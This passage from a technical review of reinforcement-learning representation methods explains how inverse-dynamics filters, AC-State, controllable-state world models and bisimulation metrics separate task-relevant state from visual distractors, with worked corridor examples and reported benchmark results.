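| MaskLAM with SAM 2.1 masks | 49% | 36% | 83% | 83% |
| LAOM-Labels | 61% | 57% | 73% | 78% |

The mask made the largest difference where the background was distracting. It also doubled the score on the control tasks without distractors, possibly because encoding even a plain scene uses some of the code's capacity. The researchers conclude that masking closes the gap to training with action labels, which is true for the robot arm but not for the control tasks. On the robot arm, a method that splits the scene into objects scored 83%, about the same as MaskLAM.

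The masks don't have to be exact. Even when the researchers shrank or enlarged them by up to three pixels, the codes matched the real actions better than those from rival methods that used no action labels. Hiding three-quarters of the agent barely raised the error.

Deciding what to put inside the mask is harder. If it covers only the robot, the ball contributes nothing to the loss, down from 0.4% when the model reconstructed every pixel. Fechner and colleagues mask the loss but leave the input whole so that the model can still use objects the agent touches. However, training encourages this only when those objects help predict how the agent's own pixels will change.

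## Keeping only what the agent can control

With MaskLAM, a person draws a box to tell the model where the agent is. An agent can partly work this out itself, because it knows which action it took at every step. Anything in the image that reveals that action is something the agent influences.

### Curiosity about the agent's own effects

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used this signal to choose what a curious agent should predict. They sort everything that can change an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls, things it can't control but that can affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and things it can't control and that don't affect it (such as leaves in a breeze). They argue that a curiosity bonus should ignore only the third group.

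Their method trains three networks together:

1. An encoder $\phi$ turns each observation into a list of 288 numbers.
2. An inverse model receives $\phi(o_t)$ and $\phi(o_{t+1})$ and infers the action $a_t$ that came between them. Its errors also train the encoder.
3. A forward model receives $\phi(o_t)$ and $a_t$ and predicts $\phi(o_{t+1})$.

The bonus is the forward model's error, with a scale $\eta$:

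$$b_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(o_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

The leaves don't help the inverse model infer whether the agent turned left, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict them. The objective only partly fits the researchers' aim, though. Another driver's car matters to the agent, but its position rarely helps the model infer the agent's action, so the encoder may leave out the car too.

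They tested the bonus in a 3D maze of nine rooms from the game Doom, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest at least 270 steps away. In one version, white noise replaced a fixed 40% of the image. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still learned to reach the vest. An agent rewarded for pixel error struggled, though it had solved the task without noise.

This noise was there wherever the agent went, so it didn't draw the agent to any particular place. It probably hurt the pixel agent by hiding the smaller differences in bonus between familiar and unfamiliar rooms, and by giving the agent a reason to avoid the vest, which ended the episode. The test is good evidence that the features filter out noise the agent can't influence. The features also helped without noise. When the agents started 350 steps from the vest, the one using the features solved the task in 66% of runs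 and the pixel agent in none.

### Why a remote control defeats the filter

An encoder that keeps only what the agent can control can still record some of the noise that the agent triggers. Suppose the agent can either wait or press a button that brings up one of 256 random pictures, and the picture is the only visible sign of a press. To tell the two actions apart, the encoder has to record enough of the picture to show that it changed.

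If the encoder sorts the pictures into $k$ groups of equal size, the new picture falls in the same group as the old one with probability $1/k$, and the press then looks the same as waiting. This happens on half of presses with two groups but only one in eight with eight groups, so training pushes the encoder to record more detail. The forward model can't predict any of that detail. Each press produces 3 bits of surprise with eight groups and 8 bits with a separate code for every picture, the same as with no filter.

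This fits the earlier results, in which a channel-changing television slowed inverse-dynamics agents in the Unity maze and noise they could trigger cut their coverage of Mountain Car by 85.9%. The filter could still work if pressing the remote had another visible effect, such as a flashing light, because the encoder could then use the light and ignore the picture.

### Three codes for a whole corridor

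Inverse dynamics can also keep too little. Suppose an agent in a long corridor can move one position left, stay, or move one position right, and leave aside what happens at the end walls. Let the encoder record only the position modulo 3, which is the remainder after dividing by 3:

- If the agent moves right, the code goes from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 0.
- If it stays, the code stays the same.
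- If it moves left, the code goes from 0 to 2, from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

These nine cases cover every pair of codes without overlap, so the inverse model identifies every action correctly. But positions 0, 3 and 6 have the same code, so an agent that relies on it can't tell an exit at position 6 from its starting point at 0. Once the forward model has learned the nine transitions, a curiosity bonus based on the code also gives the agent nothing for reaching position 6 for the first time.

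The merger breaks down if the inverse model has to infer the first of *two* actions from the positions before and after both. Suppose the agent starts at position 3 and chooses each action with equal probability:

| Position after two steps | Possible action sequences | What the first action was |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | left |
| 2 | left, stay; stay, left | left or stay |
| 3 | stay, stay; left, right; right, left | any of the three |
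| 4 | right, stay; stay, right | right or stay |
| 5 | right, right | right |

Positions 2 and 5 have the same code, which now covers one sequence starting with left, one with stay and one with right. The same is true of 1 and 4, and position 3 was already ambiguous. The inverse model can therefore only guess, with an average surprise of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Exact positions would reduce this to 0.97 bits, so training pushes the encoder to give positions three apart different codes.

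Inference across two steps can't separate positions five apart, because the agent can't reach both from one starting point in two steps. Inference across up to $K$ steps separates positions up to $2K$ apart, so a corridor of 101 positions needs 50 steps.

### Inferring how the agent got there

Efroni and colleagues turned longer inference into an exploration method called Predictive Path Elimination. The agent always starts from the same state and builds up a list of action sequences, one for each state it can reach:

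1. It extends every sequence on the list by every possible action.
2. It repeatedly picks one of the extended sequences at random, carries it out and records the final observation.
3. It trains a classifier to infer from that observation which sequence produced it.
4. If the classifier can't tell two sequences apart, they presumably lead to the same state, and the agent drops one of them.

In the corridor, the nine two-step sequences lead to five positions, so four drop out. Ducks beside the path don't affect the result, because their movement doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

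The number of episodes this requires grows polynomially with the number of states the agent can control and does not depend on how much goes on in the background. However, the proof assumes that movement is almost deterministic. With $S$ states and $H$ steps per episode, the transition probabilities may differ from deterministic ones by at most $1/(4SH)$ in total, which is 1/20,000 for 100 states and 50 steps.

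The researchers tested the method on simulated combination locks with ten actions, where a random sequence of $H$ actions earns the full reward with probability $10^{-H}$ and the observations include changing, irrelevant bits. The method solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. An agent with a random network distillation bonus solved only the two shortest, and an agent with one-step inverse dynamics solved none within 500,000 episodes. In a small grid world with coloured ellipses drifting across the image, the method stopped merging different states after 200,000 episodes per time step. Merging states is the more harmful kind of mistake because the agent may then never explore beyond one of them.

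### AC-State

A robot in a kitchen can't return to the same starting state after every attempt. Lamb and colleagues removed that requirement with AC-State, which learns from one long run. It infers only the first action between two observations $k$ steps apart:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P\big(a_t \mid f(o_t), f(o_{t+k});\, k\big)$$

The number of steps $k$ varies at random between 1 and a maximum $K$, and the encoder $f$ gives each observation one of a finite set of codes. An encoder with a separate code for every observation would also minimise this loss, so the method looks for the encoder that minimises it with the fewest codes. This encoder ignores a film playing in the background, because encoding the film would take extra codes without helping to infer any action.

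The researchers proved that, with unlimited data, this encoder recovers exactly what the agent can control together with anything that affects its control. The proof makes several assumptions:

- This part of the world has finitely many states and changes deterministically, although the background may be random.
- A single observation reveals the state, as in the exogenous block MDP.
- The agent can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps, which rules out a robot that could break or get stuck for good.
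- The data cover every state and action, and the agent's choices don't depend on the background.

If the agent tended to turn left whenever a dog appeared on a television, the television would help to infer the agent's actions, and the encoder would keep information about it. Random actions avoid this because they don't depend on what the television shows.

In one experiment, a real robot arm moved at random between nine positions for six hours, surrounded by a television, flashing lights, bobbing toy birds and people walking past. The researchers tested how accurately the arm's position could be read from each model's code. AC-State reached 99.83%, one-step inverse dynamics 86.75%, and a model trained by reconstruction 20.82%, where guessing would give 11%. The one-step model gave a single code to three positions in the middle row of the grid, the same kind of failure as in the corridor.

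Another experiment used nine small mazes side by side. The agent moved in one of them while eight other agents moved at random in the rest, and some actions sent the agent back to its starting point. Random movement reached less than a quarter of the maze. AC-State built a map of its codes, chose rarely visited codes as goals and planned routes to them, and the agent visited all 68 positions within 25,000 steps. With encoders trained by reconstruction, by predicting the next image or by a contrastive method, it visited only 20 to 25 positions. Counting visits had failed in noisy grid puzzles because every image looked new, but here the agent counted visits to codes that leave out the noise.

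The agent needs somewhat more codes than there are states. With 50 codes it explored 81% of the 68 positions, and with 80 it explored them all.

### Loops that longer inference misses

Lamb and colleagues assumed that inference across $D$ steps, the most an agent could need to get from one state to another, would always be enough. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives counterexamples.

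One has four rooms. From a hall, the agent can go into a closet, which leads straight back to the hall, or into a kitchen, which leads to a pantry and then back to the hall. The agent has a choice only in the hall. The longest trip, from the closet to the pantry, takes three steps, so $D=3$. Here is where the agent can be after leaving the hall:

| Steps after leaving | Went to the closet first | Went to the kitchen first |
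|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closet | Kitchen |
| 2 | Hall | Pantry |
| 3 | Closet or kitchen | Hall |
| 4 | Hall or pantry | Closet or kitchen |

If the agent can reach the closet in one, two or three steps, it can't reach the pantry in the same number of steps. The inverse model is given the number of steps, so it doesn't need to tell the two rooms apart, and the encoder may give them the same code. If it does and the food is in the pantry, the agent can't tell when it has arrived. Telling the rooms apart helps to infer the first action only at four steps.

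Levine and colleagues proved that if any finite number of steps is enough, then $2D^2 + D$ steps are enough. That is 21 steps for $D=3$ and 820 for $D=20$. In some environments, the number of steps needed grows with the square of $D$.

No number of steps helps if both loops have the same length. Suppose the closet leads to an attic before returning to the hall. The agent then returns to the hall every third step, whatever it does. It can never reach the kitchen and the pantry from the same starting point in the same number of steps, so the encoder may give both rooms the same code, which records only that the agent went to the kitchen first.

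The remedy is to also train the encoder with a forward model, which predicts the next code from the current code and the action. From the merged code, the next room could be the pantry or the hall, so the forward model keeps making errors until the encoder separates the merged rooms. Adding a forward model wouldn't fix the four-room example, where the closet and the pantry both lead to the hall. The agent needs the longer inference there, and the researchers proved that combining it with the forward model recovers a correct set of states.

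They tested both methods on the task with nine mazes, counting a run as successful if the agent could plan with the learned encoder. Both succeeded in all 20 runs. When the researchers changed the movement rules so that the agent could return to its position only at regular intervals, AC-State succeeded in one of 20 runs and the combined method in 19. They say such cases are unusual. If the agent can stay put in even one state, $D$ steps are enough, so the corridor, which has a "stay" action, avoids this problem.

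### What the agent needs but can't control

In all of these guarantees, the encoder drops anything that the agent can't influence and that doesn't affect the agent. A traffic light can fit this description, because its colour affects whether the car should move but not how it moves.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, analysed this problem for three training objectives. Each maximises mutual information $I$, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here $z$ is the latent state and $a$ the action:

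| Objective | What it maximises | Enough for every task? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | $I(z_{t+1};\, z_t, a_t)$ | Yes |
| State-only | $I(z_{t+k};\, z_t)$ | No |
| Inverse | $I(a_t;\, z_{t+k} \mid z_t)$ | No |

A latent state is sufficient if it never merges two states in which some action has different long-term values. An objective passes the test only if every latent state that maximises it is sufficient.

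An example shows how the inverse objective fails. There are two rooms, each with a left and a right door. The prize is behind the left door in one room and behind the right door in the other. All four places behind the doors look different, so where the agent ends up shows which door it took, even if the encoder has merged the two starting rooms. But an agent that can't tell the rooms apart finds the prize only half the time, and in the researchers' version the merged states gave a return of 0.5 instead of 1.0. Training the latent state to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help, because both rooms give the same reward before the agent opens a door.

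If the agent could choose which room to enter, AC-State's longer inference could separate them, but it can't help with things that the agent never influences. Rakelly and colleagues tested this case with a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 random steps, froze it and then trained an agent on its output. With the inverse objective, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return, and the fruit's position was hard to recover from the latent state. The gap widened when randomly coloured circles filled the background.

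The state-only objective failed in another version, where the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its present state doesn't help predict its future state unless the action is known. The latent state captured the gripper's state no better than chance.

The forward objective worked in every version of the game, but it retains all predictable information. It can therefore discard static but not a looping film. The researchers conjecture that no smaller latent state would be sufficient for every possible task. If they are right, an encoder that discards the film will be insufficient for some task in which the film matters.

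How much an agent loses by dropping the fruit depends on what it uses the features for. The 2017 curiosity agent uses them only to compute the bonus, and its policy has a separate encoder for the images, so it can still learn to catch fruit. Similarly, if a later reward depends on the background, Efroni and colleagues' agent uses its action sequences to reach every state and then learns the task from full observations. But an agent that plans using only the features can't act on anything they leave out.

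### World models that predict their own latent states

World models built on self-prediction do plan this way. Because they don't reconstruct images, they risk *collapse*, in which the encoder gives almost every image the same latent state. LeWM, a 2026 model, counters this by pushing its latent states towards a bell-curve distribution.

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, replaced that pressure with inverse dynamics. Their model, SMWM, minimises

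$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2}_{\text{predict the next latent state}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\|\hat a_t - a_t\|^2}_{\text{infer the action}}$$

If every image had the same latent state, the inverse model could only predict the average action. To do better, it needs latent states that differ in ways that reveal the action.

In a test with one controllable dot on a white background, almost all the variation in a 64-number latent state lay along two directions, which matched the dot's coordinates. Adding a second dot that moved at random didn't change this. Storing that dot's position would have increased the prediction error without helping to infer the action. This argument doesn't rule out storing a dot that moves predictably, since that need not add prediction error.

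The model also planned well when given 50 steps to reach an arrangement shown in a goal image. It succeeded 84% of the time on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, compared with 59% for the same network trained with LeWM's method. The two performed about equally well on three two-dimensional tasks.

*CF-JEPA*, which plans with only the controllable part of its latent state, gives reasons for caution about these results. LeWM's developers reported 74% on the cube task, which would cut SMWM's lead from 25 points to 10, and 86% on Reacher, where SMWM scored 66%. The cube task also hardly tests perception, because its actions move the gripper directly to a position and a planner needs little more than the goal image. *CF-JEPA* reports that success didn't change even when the camera pointed away from the robot.

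CF-JEPA splits the latent state into 128 numbers for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. When the model predicts the next latent state, it uses the action only for the controllable part. An inverse model infers the action from that part alone. A second inverse model is trained to infer the action from the other part, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. CF-JEPA also keeps LeWM's training term that pushes latent values towards a bell curve.

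The researchers compared the three models on plain scenes and on scenes with two coloured rectangles that slid along the edge of the image and never covered the task. The table gives success rates in percent. The plain-scene figures for LeWM and SMWM come from their own developers.

| Task | LeWM, plain | SMWM, plain | CF-JEPA, plain | LeWM, rectangles | SMWM, rectangles | CF-JEPA, rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
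| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 86 | 66 | 61 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 96 | 83 | 78 | 1 | 86 | 87 |
| Cube | 74 | 84 | 81 | 42 | 84 | 85 |
| TwoRoom (moving between rooms) | 87 | 99 | 95 | 33 | 98 | 95 |

LeWM's latent state collapsed. Unfamiliar images don't explain its failure, because all three models trained with the rectangles in view. On Reacher, the researchers estimated how many independent directions the latent states varied in. This number fell from 48 to 2.2 for LeWM, from 42 to 13 for CF-JEPA, and from 3.7 to 1, the lowest possible value, for SMWM. The researchers suspect Reacher is hard because the arm is thin and covers few pixels.

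With two rectangles, SMWM matched CF-JEPA on every task except Reacher, so most of the protection seems to come from the inverse-dynamics loss. The split mattered more when there were more rectangles. With 64, success on PushT fell to 27% for SMWM and 57% for CF-JEPA. With 32, success on TwoRoom fell to 46% for SMWM and 82% for CF-JEPA.

The researchers also tried a robot task in which the model had to read the arm's joints from an image with 16 rectangles. When the arm had to come within 3 centimetres of its target, CF-JEPA succeeded 53% of the time, SMWM 38% and LeWM 36%. With a tolerance of 6 centimetres, CF-JEPA led SMWM by only four percentage points.

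Filtering hurts performance on plain scenes, where CF-JEPA trailed LeWM by 25 points on Reacher and 18 on PushT. CF-JEPA even did better on PushT with rectangles than without them. The researchers attribute this to the pressure towards a bell curve, which forces the model to fill both parts of its latent state. When a plain scene has nothing uncontrollable to store, some useful information about the block ends up in the part that the planner ignores. Both SMWM and CF-JEPA also relied on tuning the weight on the inverse-dynamics loss for each task, with values from 0.1 to 30 for SMWM and from 3 to 10 for CF-JEPA.

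In these tasks, unlike the game with the falling fruit, a model can discard everything uncontrollable and still have what it needs to identify the goal, because the goal is always an image of where the agent should put itself or an object it can move. The rectangles never respond to the agent, so the tests also don't cover distractions it can control, such as a television with a remote.

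## Measuring similarity by reward and consequence

A filter that keeps only what the agent controls can discard things that matter to the task, such as falling fruit or a traffic light, because it is trained without information about the task. Another approach is to group observations by the rewards they lead to. Two observations are equivalent if, for every action, they give equal rewards and lead to equivalent observations with equal probability. This relation, called bisimulation, comes from the theory of concurrent computer processes, and Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to Markov decision processes in 2003.

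### Grouping states that behave alike

Bisimulation is the coarsest grouping of states into classes $C$ that satisfies

$$x \sim y \iff \text{for every action } a:\;\; R(x,a) = R(y,a) \;\text{ and }\; P(C \mid x,a) = P(C \mid y,a) \text{ for every } C$$

The definition looks circular because comparing two states requires the classes that the comparison is meant to produce. Starting with a single class and repeatedly splitting it avoids this problem.

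For example, an agent might be in a corridor with positions 0, 1 and 2. Its only action is to move forward, which earns a reward of 1 on the move from 1 to 2 and nothing otherwise. At position 2, the agent stays where it is. A film plays on the wall, so the agent can see thousands of different images at each position.

1. All the images start in one class.
2. Moving forward earns 1 from position 1 and 0 from the others, so the images of position 1 split off.
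3. Moving forward from position 0 leads into the new class, while position 2 leads back to itself, so these two separate as well.

No class splits after that. Any two images of position 0 give the same reward and lead to position 1, whatever the film shows, so the thousands of images end up in three classes.

### From classes to distances

Bisimulation requires exact equality. Suppose two starting states both give zero reward. The first leads to position 1 with probability 0.50 and the second with probability 0.51, and otherwise both lead to position 2. The two states have almost the same value, but bisimulation puts them in different classes. An agent that estimates probabilities from data would rarely find two probabilities that match exactly.

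Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, write it as

$$d(x,y) = \max_a \Big[\, |R(x,a) - R(y,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid x,a),\, P(\cdot \mid y,a)\big) \Big]$$

The original version typically weights the two terms by $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, which only rescales the distances. A distance of zero means the two states are bisimilar.

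$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. If each distribution is a pound of sand spread over the states, with more sand on the more probable ones, $W_d$ is the least work needed to turn the first spread into the second. The work of moving some sand is its amount times the distance $d$ it travels. For the two starting states, one hundredth of the sand has to move from position 2 to position 1. If those positions are a distance of 1 apart, the work is 0.01, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the starting states are only 0.009 apart.

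The amount that moving probability between two next states adds to the total depends on the distance $d$ between them, the same distance that the formula defines. If the two states are equivalent, the move adds nothing, however different they look.

### The corridor worked through

The formula can be solved by setting all distances to zero and applying it repeatedly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the corridor takes two rounds:

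| Round | $d(1,2)$ | $d(0,2)$ | $d(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In round 1, only the immediate rewards count, so positions 0 and 2 look identical. Round 2 also counts the next states. Position 0 leads to position 1 and position 2 leads to itself. These next states are a distance of 1 apart, which adds $0.9 \times 1$ to the distance between positions 0 and 2. In general, each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the procedure always converges.

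The distance between two images of position 0 with different film frames starts at zero and stays there. Their rewards are equal, and their next images both show position 1, so matching the two distributions of next images only moves probability between images at distance zero. Luo and colleagues prove this for every exogenous block MDP, so it holds for static as well as for a looping film.

Ferns and colleagues also proved that the distance limits how much the best achievable returns can differ:

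$$|V^*(x) - V^*(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

States that are close under the metric have similar values, but states that are far apart may too. Positions 0, 1 and 2 have values 0.9, 1 and 0. Positions 1 and 2 differ in value by 1 and positions 0 and 2 by 0.9, which equal their distances. Positions 0 and 1 differ in value by only 0.1, but their distance is 1.9. When there is one action and no randomness, the metric adds up the discounted gaps between two sequences of rewards. Position 0 earns 0 and then 1, while position 1 earns 1 and then 0, so the discounted gaps are 1 and 0.9. These differences nearly cancel in the values because they have opposite signs.

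The bound also implies that if every state lies within $\epsilon$ of the centre of its group, treating each group as one state changes the values by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\epsilon$ in the corridor.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards many steps away have little effect on the distance between two states. In a corridor of 101 positions with the same reward at the end, the distance between the first and last positions is $0.9^{99} \approx 0.00003$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases it to 0.37.

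### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Castro and colleagues put the practical cost of one round at about $N^5$ operations per action for $N$ states, or ten billion for a corridor of 100 positions. With camera images, $N$ is astronomically large. The maximum over actions adds another difficulty, since it requires knowing what every action would do in every state, including actions the agent would never choose. Pablo Castro had proposed a version in 2020 that follows only the current policy $\pi$:

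$$d^\pi(x,y) = |r^\pi_x - r^\pi_y| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi_x, P^\pi_y\big)$$

where $r^\pi_x$ and $P^\pi_x$ are the reward and the next-state distribution, averaged over the actions that the policy takes in $x$.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used this to train an encoder. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), never stores a table of distances. It shapes the latent space so that the distance between two latent states equals the distance in the formula:

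1. Training draws a batch of past transitions and pairs each with another at random.
2. The encoder turns the two observations into latent states $z_i$ and $z_j$.
3. A learned model $\hat P$ predicts each next latent state as a bell curve with a mean and a spread.
4. The encoder adjusts to reduce

$$\Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid z_i,a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

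$W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for bell curves. The formula uses only the difference between the two means and the difference between the two spreads, so computing $W_2$ doesn't require solving a transport problem.

On simulated robot tasks with plain backgrounds, an agent that learned by reconstruction generally did best. With moving circles or natural videos behind the robot, DBC kept its performance while its rivals lost much of theirs. In a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles, the DBC agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent with no extra training signal for its encoder and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict the reward and the next latent state. But the DeepMDP agent had gentler collisions. The learning curves average only three runs.

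An encoder trained on walking also worked for standing and running without further training. The researchers proved that such transfer works when the new reward depends on a subset of the factors behind the old one. By the same argument, an encoder trained for walking would ignore objects that the robot must pick up in a later task.

The policy-dependent distance is still in use. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds it to a world model that learns by self-prediction, to keep irrelevant visual features out of planning.

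### MICo and SimSR

MICo, the method of Castro and colleagues, avoids the transport problem by comparing random samples:

$$U(x,y) = |r^\pi_x - r^\pi_y| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(x',y')\big]$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are next states drawn independently from $x$ and $y$. This has the same form as the equation for the value of a policy. The "state" is a pair of states, and the "reward" is the gap between their rewards. An agent can therefore learn $U$ from pairs of stored transitions with standard methods for learning values, and $U$ still limits how much the policy's values can differ. In experiments, adding MICo to several existing agents improved their scores on Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

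The drawback of MICo is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Suppose a starting state leads to position 1 or position 2 with equal probability. Two independent draws of the next position differ half the time, and the positions are 1 apart, so with a discount factor of 0.9, $U(x,x) = 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.45$. The Wasserstein distance would be zero, since the two distributions are identical. Two images of that starting state with different film frames are also 0.45 apart, so MICo no longer guarantees that the film is ignored when transitions are random.

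*SimSR* (Zang, Li and Wang, 2021) keeps the sampling but measures the distance between latent states as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so every latent state is at distance zero from itself. However, this distance can't exceed 2. If the corridor's reward were 2 instead of 1, positions 0 and 1 would be 3.8 apart, which no arrangement of latent states could reproduce.

### Before the first reward

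Policy-dependent distances fail when the agent has not yet found any reward. All the rewards it has seen are zero, so a distance of zero between every pair of states satisfies the formula. The encoder then learns to give every image the same latent state. This removes both the film and the agent's position, and losing the position makes the first reward harder to find.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) proved in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* that the distance between two states is at most the largest difference in reward under the current policy, divided by $1-\gamma$. They also proved that in a deterministic world the average distance equals the average reward difference divided by $1-\gamma$. Suppose one state in a thousand earns 1 and the rest earn 0. Two states drawn at random differ in reward about 0.2% of the time, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the average distance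 is 0.2, although distances could be as large as 100. In real agents the distances may not collapse completely, because the encoder in DBC also learns from the errors in the agent's value estimates. But those errors also carry little information when all rewards are zero.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tried two remedies, inverse dynamics, which needs no reward, and a curiosity bonus for errors in predicting the next latent state. In one test, Mountain Car with random numbers appended to the observation, every agent without the bonus scored near zero. DBC solved the task only when the researchers both added the bonus and limited the size of its latent states.

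Adding a curiosity bonus brings back the noisy-TV problem in a new form. The bonus becomes part of the reward in the metric, so two states that differ only in how badly the model predicts them count as different. If the encoder still records some noise, that noise produces a bonus, and training on the metric then pushes the encoder to keep recording it. The researchers expect the bonus to fade with learning, but it wouldn't fade for true noise.

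*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the observed reward difference with a difference between random draws from a learned reward predictor. The predictor always has some minimum spread $\sigma$, so two draws differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13\sigma$ on average even where all rewards are zero. This prevents collapse, but if the spread is the same everywhere, the draws differ just as much for two images of one position as for two distant positions. The noise then sets the scale of the latent space but doesn't help arrange states within it. That information has to come from what the predictor learns. Because it predicts the sum of rewards over several steps, it can separate states some way ahead of a reward once the agent has found one. The agent outperformed recent baselines on robot-arm and maze tasks. It also uses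 its metric for exploration, with a potential-based bonus for moving away from the average of recent experience.

*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) takes reward out of the metric and compares states by what the agent can control, now and later. This metric can't collapse for lack of reward, but if it is the only training signal, nothing trains the encoder to record the traffic light, which the agent can't control.

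### Errors in the learned model

DBC compares predicted next states, so errors in its transition model distort its distances. If the model tends to predict latent states that are farther apart than the real ones, the target distances grow. The encoder then spreads its latent states to match, which makes the model's next predictions even farther apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this runaway growth on a pole-balancing task where only a hundredth of the usual range of angles earned a reward. They stopped it by capping the length of every latent state at half the largest distance possible in theory, and the agent then reached the maximum return.

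Smaller errors also matter. The same researchers bounded the error in the values of a policy when an agent merges states by a learned distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound contains the transition model's error multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \times \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 19{,}800$$

A model error of 0.005 therefore contributes 99 to the bound, when no value can exceed 100. This is a worst case, and the true error may be far smaller, but at realistic levels of accuracy the bound is almost uninformative. Giving the future less weight in the metric than in the return shrinks the multiplier but adds a separate error from undervaluing long-term consequences. The researchers got surprisingly strong results that way.

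### Distances that depend on the policy

Because $d^\pi$ follows the policy instead of comparing all actions, it can also be zero between states that need different actions. In the earlier example of two rooms with a prize behind opposite doors, suppose the prize is worth 1 and the episode ends once a door is opened. An agent that picks doors at random earns 0.5 on average in both rooms, so $d^\pi = 0$ and the encoder may merge them. The original metric puts the rooms at a distance of 1, because opening the left door earns 1 in one room and 0 in the other.

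The metric can also make the opposite mistake and separate views that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Suppose an agent beside the pond can take a reward of 0.9 now, or wait one step and take 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both choices are worth 0.9 and are optimal. If the policy takes the immediate reward when a duck is on the left and waits when it is on the right, the two views differ by 0.9 in immediate reward and by $0.9 \times 1$ in what follows. The distance is 1.8, though only the duck has changed. Luo and colleagues use a similar case to show that the policy-dependent metric may keep distractors even when the policy is optimal. They prove that it removes them if the policy already chooses its actions independently of the background, but the metric was supposed to help produce that property. In practice, the methods also compare rewards from stored experience, in which older versions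 of the policy chose the actions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, address the first mistake. The usual formula averages each state's rewards and then takes the difference, which hides everything but the average. They take the difference for each pair of actions first and then average:

$$G\big((x,a),(y,b)\big) = |R(x,a) - R(y,b)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(x',y')\big], \qquad U(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{a,b \sim \pi}\big[G\big((x,a),(y,b)\big)\big]$$

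For the two rooms, $U$ is now 0.5 instead of 0, but it still doesn't distinguish them, because under a random policy a room is also 0.5 away from itself. $G$ does distinguish them, because it compares state-action pairs. Opening the left door in the first room is at distance 1 from opening it in the second, and at distance 0 from opening it in another view of the first room. Training fits $G$ with a network that receives the latent state and the action, so the encoder has to represent the two rooms differently.

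The second change lets training adjust the balance between the reward difference and the distance between next states, which earlier methods fixed. The researchers argue that the right balance depends on the task and the stage of training. However, the weight that sets this balance is trained on the same loss as the networks, so it may settle where the target is easiest to match.

They added the original and revised versions of MICo and SimSR to DrQ-v2, a strong agent that learns from randomly shifted images. Across nine robot tasks, each original version did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven, while revised MICo beat it on eight and revised SimSR on all nine. The revision helped most on Reacher Hard, where it raised MICo's score from 307 to 963 and SimSR's from 95 to 857, compared with 572 for DrQ-v2 alone. The MICo and SimSR scores are averages of three runs. All the backgrounds were plain,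 so the experiment shows that the revision helps an agent learn but doesn't test whether it helps with distractors.

### Testing the metric separately

Luo and colleagues asked how much of these methods' success comes from the metric. They compared five metric methods: DBC, DBC with the cap on latent states, MICo, SimSR and RAP, which corrects the reward difference for the randomness of the policy. The baselines were DeepMDP and soft actor-critic (SAC), the learning algorithm that all the other methods build on, here with no extra loss for the encoder. They tested 370 combinations of task and noise. In some, the agent received the robot's joint positions and speeds along with irrelevant random numbers. In others, it saw images with a photograph, a video or random noise in the background.

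Most earlier studies reported only the return, which can be high for reasons unrelated to the encoder. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured how well the encoder ignores noise. Let Pos be the average distance between the latent states of two observations with the same task-relevant state but different noise, and Neg the average distance between those of two randomly chosen observations. The *denoising factor* is

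$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}$$

A perfect encoder has Pos = 0 and scores 1, while an encoder that mostly records noise scores about 0. An encoder that records only the agent's position modulo 3 also scores 1, even though it merges distant positions, so the factor has to be read together with the return.

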